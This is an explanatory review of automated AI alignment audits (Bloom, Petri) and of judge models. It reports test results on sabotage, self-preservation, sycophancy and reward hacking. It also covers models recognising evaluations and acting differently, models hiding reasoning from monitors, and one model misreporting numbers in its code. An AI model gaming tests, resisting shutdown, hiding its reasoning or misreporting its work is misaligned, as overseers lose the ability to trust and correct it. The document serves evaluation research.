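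Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on delusional sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. They ran three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 rollouts in all. They designed and generated the four tests in only a few days. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

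Some differences between models were very large. Anthropic reports elicitation rates for delusional sycophancy of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On self-preferential bias, by contrast, most GPT models scored between 53% and 61%. With 300 independent rollouts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so the order of those models is uncertain.

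The sabotage rate means something different from the other three. In the system prompt, the rollout agent tells the target to secretly pursue a harmful side goal, such as raising the prices of certain flights while running an airline's booking system. The rate therefore reflects whether a model can and will follow such an instruction, and a model that never sabotages anything on its own initiative could still score high.

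Claude models had the lowest rates overall, but the judge was also a Claude model, Opus 4.1. Judges can favour related models, a bias that the next section examines. But Opus 4.1 did not always give Claude models low rates, since it gave itself a rate of 85% on self-preservation.

### Finding behaviour that researchers had planted

Nobody knows how sycophantic a commercial model really is, so there is no true rate to compare with Bloom's. Gupta and colleagues instead gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet a system prompt that told it to behave in an odd way, and compared it with the same model without the prompt. They did this for ten quirks and hid the prompt from the rollout agent and the judge. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from its baseline for nine of them. The rates for four quirks give an idea of the differences:

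| Quirk | Baseline model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Defends inanimate objects as if they had moral worth | About 0% | 68–72% |
| Defers to users even when they are wrong | About 0% | 43–45% |
| Writes code that only fits the known tests | About 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself (with examples in the seed) | About 65% | About 57% |

Self-promotion was the exception. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the baseline model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so Bloom had not missed a difference between them.

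This is good evidence that Bloom can detect an obvious quirk, but the task was easier than most real ones. The system prompt described each quirk in the same words as Bloom's seed, so Bloom was looking for exactly what the altered model was told to do. Many of the gaps were also tens of points wide. The experiment did not test whether Bloom can detect small differences, such as whether a developer's new version is slightly more sycophantic than the last one.

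### How closely the judge matches people

Gupta and colleagues also labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Forty transcripts leave a fair amount of uncertainty, which Fisher's transformation can estimate roughly:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

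For r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.29 and the margin is 0.32, which converts back to an interval of about 0.75 to 0.92 for the correlation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.86, so it may be nearly as good a judge as Opus 4.1. GPT-5, at 0.47, was probably worse. Gupta and colleagues point out that they had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes the two Claude models made, which partly explains why those two did best.

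The correlation of 0.86 probably overstates the agreement a little, since it is the highest of 11. The transcripts also covered the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation, as with MACEval's wide pool of models. However, the elicitation rate depends mostly on separating high scores from the rest, and Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels best at the two ends of the scale.

The judges also differed in reliability. When each judge scored the same 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot, especially for self-preservation.

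### A different rollout model gives a different result

The agent that plays the user also affects the outcome. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, always with Opus 4.1 as judge. One quirk was "increasing pep", a tone that becomes more energetic as the conversation goes on. With three of the four models, the altered target scored about six points higher than its baseline on the ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 the difference was about one point.

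Anyone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was nearly normal. A low elicitation rate shows that a particular agent, with a particular seed, rarely brought out the behaviour, and the rate can be much higher with another agent. Gupta and colleagues did, however, find GPT-5 the best at simulating complex technical settings, such as coding.

This makes it risky to compare runs from different dates. If a laboratory tests one version of its model with an old rollout agent and the next version with a newer one, a change in the rate could come from the model or the agent. To find out which, the laboratory has to rerun the old version with the new agent. Gupta and colleagues recommend citing every Bloom result with its seed, which records the models and settings.

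The ideation model matters too. For a test of political bias, Grok 4 wrote many more Democratic-leaning questions than the other models, while GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. A target that looks balanced on GPT-5's questions could therefore look biased on Grok 4's.

In a case study of self-preferential bias in four Claude models, Bloom was given four example transcripts that imitated another method Anthropic had used, and it reproduced the ranking from that method. The ranking changed, however, when Gupta and colleagues varied Bloom's settings. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. W was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples, 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluator model reasoned.

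They call the rankings mostly robust to the first two changes. But if the same one of the four models always comes last, W is at least 0.6, even when the other three share the remaining ranks equally. The two higher values may therefore reflect little more than agreement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased. Anthropic's announcement puts Sonnet 4.5 last regardless of the settings, which does not fit a W of 0.38.

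### When the target notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a target model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens the validity of all these results, because researchers want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get an excellent elicitation rate, and repeating the test would confirm that rate.

The simplest measure is verbalised awareness, which counts how often the target writes that the situation looks like a test. In Bloom's four main tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 did so repeatedly. A model can recognise a test without writing so, which makes this count a minimum.

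For Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of clue that a scenario is a test. Some come from the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to secret information. A seed often needs these because they create the temptation it is meant to test. Others come from the surroundings, such as a user who talks implausibly or tools whose outputs contradict each other, and a better auditor could avoid them.

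To address the second kind, Anthropic used a realism classifier, a model that checks everything the auditor is about to send and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. People also revised the seeds. On Claude models, the classifier reduced verbalised awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes a rate of 40% would fall to about 21%.

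When the tests became more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which now came later and among more routine material. A lower score after such a change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves better.

### Comparing audits with real conversations

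In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the audit. It would be about 50% if the two were impossible to tell apart. This measure does not depend on what the target writes about its suspicions.

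Their main experiment tested for reward hacking, which here means changing a software test so that it passes instead of repairing the program. The auditor gave the target a program with a real bug and a test that no repair could satisfy, and told it not to change the tests. They ran ten audits for each of five such scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor, the target and the judge.

The realism win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri. It rose to 32.8% when Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool descriptions and code, including one bug from the plotting library Matplotlib. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated program.

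The improvement is large, though the judge still picked the right transcript about two times in three. The improvement also depends on the real transcripts used for comparison, some of which were the first author's own coding sessions and less dramatic than a typical audit. Judges differ greatly in how well they spot an audit, so a newer model might identify the same audit transcripts more often.

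More realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Perhaps suspecting a test had little effect on its behaviour in these tasks. Or, as Kissane and colleagues suggest, a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or is not, in a test. An audit that still loses most comparisons may not have made the model that certain.

Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In one scenario, the target learned that a newer model would replace it and had a chance to prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero even with the library. A more detailed seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to that seed raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests, so some scenarios may never reach 50% however well the auditor performs.

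Sycophancy tests also gained little. They consist mostly of the user's messages, and showing the auditor many real messages from users in unusual or vulnerable situations did not make the ones it wrote much more convincing. This seriously limits tests such as the one with the pet owner, which works only if she sounds like a real person.

### Real software around the target

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, built its own version of Petri for coding agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used it to simulate a research assistant inside an AI company and test whether four models would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably distinguish the simulated transcripts from real ones. Models were also much less likely to consider that they might be in a test than with ordinary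 Petri.

That success may not last as models improve. In a sabotage evaluation that included the newer Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, though they may not do so unprompted during a task.

Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, separates the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently. Anthropic also added Dish, which runs the target inside the real software that normally surrounds it, with its real system prompt, so the auditor no longer has to invent either. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results. Bloom became part of Petri at the same time.

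With this version, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people would see the results as neutral. A company whose models Petri tests no longer controls it. But neutrality also depends on which models act as auditor and judge. In Meridian Labs' introductory example, both are Claude models, while the target comes from OpenAI. Users can choose other models for these roles and can turn on the realism filter, which is off by default.

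A newer technique, critique refinement, uses the target model to improve the test it is about to take. The auditor drafts a message, the target criticises its realism, and the auditor writes a second draft. The target then picks the more realistic draft. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for three of four models and halved their verbalised awareness, but the win rate stayed below 50%. In the more realistic audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 behaved slightly worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better. The method also relies on the target's honesty, because a model could give bad advice to keep its tests recognisable.

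### How much awareness there is, and what it changes

The latest models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. The model was not necessarily sure in these cases, and it did not necessarily act differently. The figure covers only this model in AISI's pre-release testing, so it doesn't show how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro too.

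Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, is a different measure. It is the share of automated audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice, based on the model's internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

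Internal measurements may become more important because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes GPT-6 Astra solving mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to. It is unknown whether they do this unprompted in ordinary use, but a count of written suspicions would miss it if they did.

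*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of the expected effect. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and a correct description shifted them in the opposite direction from a wrong one.

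A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the model cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

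The two results may be compatible. The line for Fable 5.2 mentioned behaviour, so it may have revealed the purpose of the test as well as the fact that it was a test. If a model's guess about the purpose matters most, no fixed correction can convert a test score into a rate for ordinary use. A model that wrongly thinks it is being tested for obedience might ignore a warning it would otherwise heed, and a model that guesses correctly might look safer than it is.

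### The work that people still do

In Bloom and Petri, people do most of their work before and after the automatic part. Someone has to decide what counts as delusional sycophancy, and that decision affects every score. For example, they have to decide whether a user who plans her week by horoscope holds a fantastical belief. A judge will treat such cases consistently, but may not treat them as the researcher intended.

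In the next phase, which Gupta and colleagues describe as the most hands-on, researchers generate a few sample conversations, check whether they capture the intended behaviour, and adjust the settings and prompts. Anthropic's researchers refined Petri's seeds in a similar way. They tried drafts on several models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, read the transcripts and rewrote what did not work. They often had to add background, such as specific names and places, so that the auditor was less likely to invent something implausible. Kissane and colleagues also filled their library of real materials by hand.

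Someone still has to read the transcripts thoroughly after the run. On peralice's benchmark, automatic graders had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. peralice skimmed them and, going by the model's explanations, thought the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

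## Audits of model judges and what their errors do to scores

Bloom calculates an elicitation rate from one judge's high scores, so the judge's mistakes directly affect the result, as they do in any test that relies on a judge. Two audits from 2026 measured how often judges go wrong and whether a judge that does well on one kind of task also does well on another.

### The best judge depends on the benchmark

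Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models from nine companies compare pairs of answers, producing about 541,000 judgments. They ran the tests in March and April 2026, when GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were new. The pairs came from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons by human experts, who could also declare a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, each labeled with the objectively correct answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

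The table gives Cohen's kappa for six of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
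| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench (the paper's abstract gives 14), and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between two of the benchmarks. Part of this movement is noise, because the judges ranked 5th to 17th on MT-Bench are within 3.5 points of each other and each has a margin of error of about three points. But Llama's kappa on JudgeBench is 0.283, far below Opus 4.6's 0.875. Llama predicts which answer people will like about as well as the other judges do, and is much worse at identifying the correct one.

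On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the experts was 79 to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If chance agreement is about a third, 85% raw agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes pairs that experts called a tie and kappa includes them. With ties counted, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%. GPT-4 reached about that level in 2023, and the experts agreed with each other about as often, so MT-Bench has little room left to show that one judge is better than another.

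Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the judges' reasoning to make the conditions similar, so a judge that reasons before it answers may do better. None of the three benchmarks contains long agent transcripts like Petri's. The ranks changed so much between these three tests of short answers that a good result on any of them is weak evidence of how well a judge would grade such transcripts.

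### Repeatable verdicts can still depend on the order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without this bias should choose each position half the time. They measured the bias as the distance from that half:

position bias = |share of wins for the first position − 0.5|

They also measured test-retest reliability, which is 1 if a judge gives the same verdicts every time it repeats the comparisons. The last two columns show how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places:

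| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit and also the most biased. It favoured one position 69% of the time in every run. Repeating a test cannot reveal a bias that stays the same across runs.

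A judge with a low position bias can still be unreliable. MiniMax M2.7 has a position bias of only 0.020, but it changed its verdict almost as often as Qwen 3 8B when the order was swapped. Its changes went in both directions, so they cancelled out in the average. Some were probably random, since M2.7 was also less consistent when the order stayed the same.

Swapping the order of the two answers usually changes more verdicts on harder tasks. Across 17 judges, the average share of changed verdicts rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judgments, and with GPT-4o-mini it would leave more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs undecided.

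### A newer judge is not always a better one

Anyone who runs a test for several years will eventually have to replace its judge, because companies retire old models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared upgrading to a larger model in the same series (Qwen3 with 1.7, 4, 14 or 32 billion parameters) with upgrading to the next release (MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). Two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as reference points.

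The first three datasets in the table consist of pairs of answers. The pairs in LLMBar are adversarial, meaning the worse answer can easily look like the better one. In Judge's Verdict, the judge gives a single answer one of three grades.

| Dataset | Items | Accuracy, Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy, Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
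| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A Qwen3 model almost 20 times larger was much better on LLMBar, somewhat better on Chatbot Arena and no better on the other two. Yang, Hou and Yang also tested each step up, such as from 4 to 14 billion parameters, on the three datasets of pairs. After correction for the number of tests, only two of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference, both between the smallest Qwen3 and the next one up. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points. LLMBar and PandaLM have fewer than 1,000 pairs each, so small improvements there could have gone unnoticed.

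More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed 11.7 to 14.7%. Across the eight judges, accuracy and the share of verdicts changed had a correlation of −0.957, though this comes from a single dataset and two families of models.

The two audits seem to disagree about length bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between verdict and difference in length for all 21 judges, and concluded that length is now a minor concern. Yang, Hou and Yang added a harmless but useless passage to answers and measured the resulting bias at 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and still about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. MiniMax M2.7 was in both audits, and its correlation of 0.0004 was the smallest that Norman and colleagues found.

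The padding experiment tests length bias more directly than a correlation does, because it changes only the length. A correlation also reflects quality. If longer answers are better on average, a fair judge will prefer them somewhat, so a correlation of zero could mean that the judge penalises length. Length bias has probably shrunk since 2023, as Norman and colleagues say, but padding can still change some verdicts.

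### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may choose its own answer when that answer really is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing only answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

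Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. To count as a preference, it had to choose its own answer both times. The same model also judged pairs in which neither answer was its own, and one of the two served as the target. The bias is the difference:

self-preference = share of own answers chosen − share of target answers chosen

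LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, at 30.7 percentage points, because it chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias, at −22.9 points, with rates of 19.3% and 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three had a bias close to zero.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Seven of the 20 models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 managed only 55%, little better than guessing. Ten of the 13 competent judges were still biased by more than eight points, six in favour of themselves and four in favour of others. The remaining three were within eight points either way.

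The size of each bias is less certain. The two scoring models differed from each other by 0.54 points on average, more than the 0.25 points that separate "equal" from "unequal" pairs. Some answers in the equal pairs were probably better than their opponents, and a judge that correctly favored them would look biased. In a check on 1,000 answers, with the closest cases deliberately included, the method agreed with three experts on 79.8% of pairs. This level of agreement supports the large differences in the results more than the small ones.

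A judge's bias toward its own answers can also extend to those of related models, which is the concern about Bloom's Claude judge, Opus 4.1. Yang, Hu and colleagues did not separate these two preferences, and Opus 4.1 was not among the 20 models they studied, so their results neither confirm nor rule out that concern.

One partial remedy for self-preference is to have the judge compare the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then count the five verdicts. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' test on four biased models, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help.

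### Influences that judges do not mention

A judge usually gives reasons for its verdict, which a researcher might read to check for bias. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether this works. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts, and gave the texts in each pair different invented labels, such as dates of 1950 and 2025. Then they swapped the labels without changing the texts.

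GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 30 percentage points more often when the 2025 label moved to that answer, but never mentioned the date in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative writing, also without mentioning the date. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Judges also preferred texts labeled "human" to those labeled "LLM", and texts labeled "expert" to both, but acknowledged these labels in at most 2% of cases.

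A date can matter for a factual answer, since the newer one may be more up to date, but it is harder to see why it should improve a story. The six judges date from 2025 or earlier and had to keep their reasons short, so newer judges may be more open about what influenced them or less easily swayed. Still, a plausible reason is weak evidence of what decided a verdict, so it is safer to remove names, dates and other irrelevant details before the judge sees the text. People can also write answers to win over a judge regardless of quality. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys the security of these systems.

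### How a change of judge looks like a change in the models

Suppose a judge passes or fails single answers. Let t be the target model's true pass rate, s the share of right answers that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The reported pass rate is then

reported rate = s·t + f·(1 − t)

Judge A passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Judge B is better and passes 95% and 5%. For a model whose true rate is 50%, judge A reports 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55%. The other results follow in the same way:

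| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Reported by judge A | 55% | 76% | 21 points |
| Reported by judge B | 50% | 77% | 27 points |

Judge A overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one. Its two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, cancel out when a model's true rate of correct answers is 66.7%. Below that rate, the wrong answers it accepts raise the score more than the right answers it rejects lower it.

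If a laboratory replaces judge A with judge B, the weaker model appears to lose five points and the stronger one to gain one, although neither has changed. The switch can even make a real improvement look like a decline. If the weaker model's next version has a true rate of 54%, it scores 53.6% under judge B, below the 55% the old version scored under judge A. The laboratory can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the judge only by having both judges grade the same answers.

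A judge that makes errors at the same rates for every model still preserves their order. But it may pass wrong answers from some models more often than from others. Suppose model X has a true rate of 72% and model Y 70%, but Y writes so confidently that judge A passes 35% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% of X's. X then scores 70.4% and Y scores 73.5%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a case in which a judge's errors reverse the ranking of two models. The judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right and ten more, while model Y gets them right and 15 more. The judge marks an answer as right if it matches its own, so on the 20 questions it gets wrong, it marks wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. X therefore scores 90 and Y, the better model, scores 85. When Dorner and colleagues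 used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the order of the top ten models changed a great deal, even though Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

A judge that agrees with the truth most of the time can still rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with an agreement rate of *a* can be wrong about a model's score by up to 1 − *a* in either direction. Two models are therefore certain to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *a*), which is 30 points for an agreement rate of 85%. To guarantee the right order for leading models that are two points apart, the judge would have to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time. This is the worst case, and real judges usually do better, but we can't tell how much better from the agreement rate alone.

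### Correcting the score

If s and f are known, the true rate follows from the reported one:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For judge A and the stronger model, this gives (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80%. The formula comes from medical statistics, where it corrects for the errors of a diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges and add a margin of error. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations instead take the judge's verdicts as true or rely on rules of thumb.

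The correction needs answers that both the judge and people have graded. They must include answers that people marked right, to estimate s, and answers that people marked wrong, to estimate f. With m₁ right answers, m₀ wrong answers and n further answers that only the judge has graded, the standard error is roughly

SE = √[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + t²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)

where o is the reported rate. Suppose judge A has graded 1,000 answers from the weaker model, and people have labelled 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The corrected rate is then 50% with a margin of 8.3 points. Without the correction, the result would be 55% with a margin of 3.1 points, which looks more precise and excludes the true value.

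With an error-prone judge, the labels might be better used without the judge. If people graded 200 of the weaker model's answers themselves, the margin would be 6.9 points. With judge A, the corrected margin would be 7.0 points even with unlimited grades from the judge. With judge B, the same 200 labels and 1,000 grades give a margin of 4.8 points. According to Lee and colleagues, if a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the correction can beat human grading alone only if that accuracy is above about 85%, and then only for models that are neither very good nor very bad. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

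The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the new ones. It is more flexible than other methods because the share of right answers may differ between the two sets. But a new model can make new kinds of mistakes, and the judge's error rates may then change. If the laboratory applies A's usual error rates to the confident model Y, the correction raises Y's score from 73.5% to 76.4%, further from the true 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one set of labelled answers for several models without justification.

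Correcting judges' estimates with error rates measured on other data can be unreliable. For the audit of image benchmarks, Guo also had two judges estimate the share of wrong labels in part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images. The corrected estimate ranged from 42% to 87% with error rates borrowed from four other sets of images, and was 48% with error rates from human labels on the benchmark itself.

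*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates error rates without human labels, from how several imperfect graders agree and disagree. The method requires the graders' errors to be independent, given the true answer and known features of the item, such as its difficulty. Juries depend on a similar assumption, and the evidence on whether it holds for them is discouraging.

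### Why juries help less than expected

A jury is a group of judges that decides by majority. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the second and third judge add nothing. Between these extremes, the gain disappears quickly. The table uses the same statistical model as Yang, Hou and Yang, with an error correlation of 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

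| Error correlation | Accuracy of a three-judge majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

Real correlations are near the bottom of the table. When Yang, Hou and Yang asked the same judge several times, with some randomness in its replies, the correlation on LLMBar was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Qwen3 1.7B scored 46.3% alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about eight percentage points. Using the measured correlation reduced the typical error to less than one point.

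Mixing different models should help because they have different weaknesses, but mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. In *Beyond Consensus*, the model validators all missed some of the same invalid labels. A mixed jury, like the three judges in Petri 2.0, can still dilute the self-preference of one company's models, but it can't be relied on to remove errors that all its members share.

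Yang, Hou and Yang also let two judges debate for up to three rounds. When Qwen3 4B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24.3 percentage points to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone had scored 90.0%, so the weaker judge may have just adopted GLM-5.1's verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang caution that part of the change could be an artefact, because their program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer and did not log how often this happened.

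### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A jury does the same amount of work on every item. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposes letting a judge decide only when its confidence reaches a threshold. A cheap judge goes first. If its confidence is too low, the item goes to a stronger, more expensive judge, and if that judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

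Suppose the cheap judge is confident about 600 of 1,000 comparisons and agrees with people on 558 of those. The stronger judge decides another 300 and agrees with people on 264. The system has accepted 900 verdicts, 91.3% of which match the human ones, and left 100 comparisons undecided.

The user chooses the level of agreement in advance, say 90%, and the method sets the thresholds so that the accepted verdicts reach it. This guarantee is statistical and requires a sample of human verdicts on similar items. It no longer applies if the new items differ from that sample, for example because a new model writes in a different style.

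The method assumes that the more confident a judge is, the less likely it is to disagree with people. The follow-up paper, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, points out that this may not hold in practice. The assumption would fail for a judge that was most confident about the answers it misjudged. The paper therefore trains a separate estimator of confidence.

The guarantee covers only the accepted verdicts' agreement with people, who can be wrong. The undecided items are likely to be the hardest. If an evaluator drops them, the final score comes from an easier test than the original, and it can favour a model whose weak answers are often left undecided. Having people grade these items would solve the problem, at a cost that depends on how many there are.

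### How many human labels a judge can save

Correction and escalation both need human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than half.

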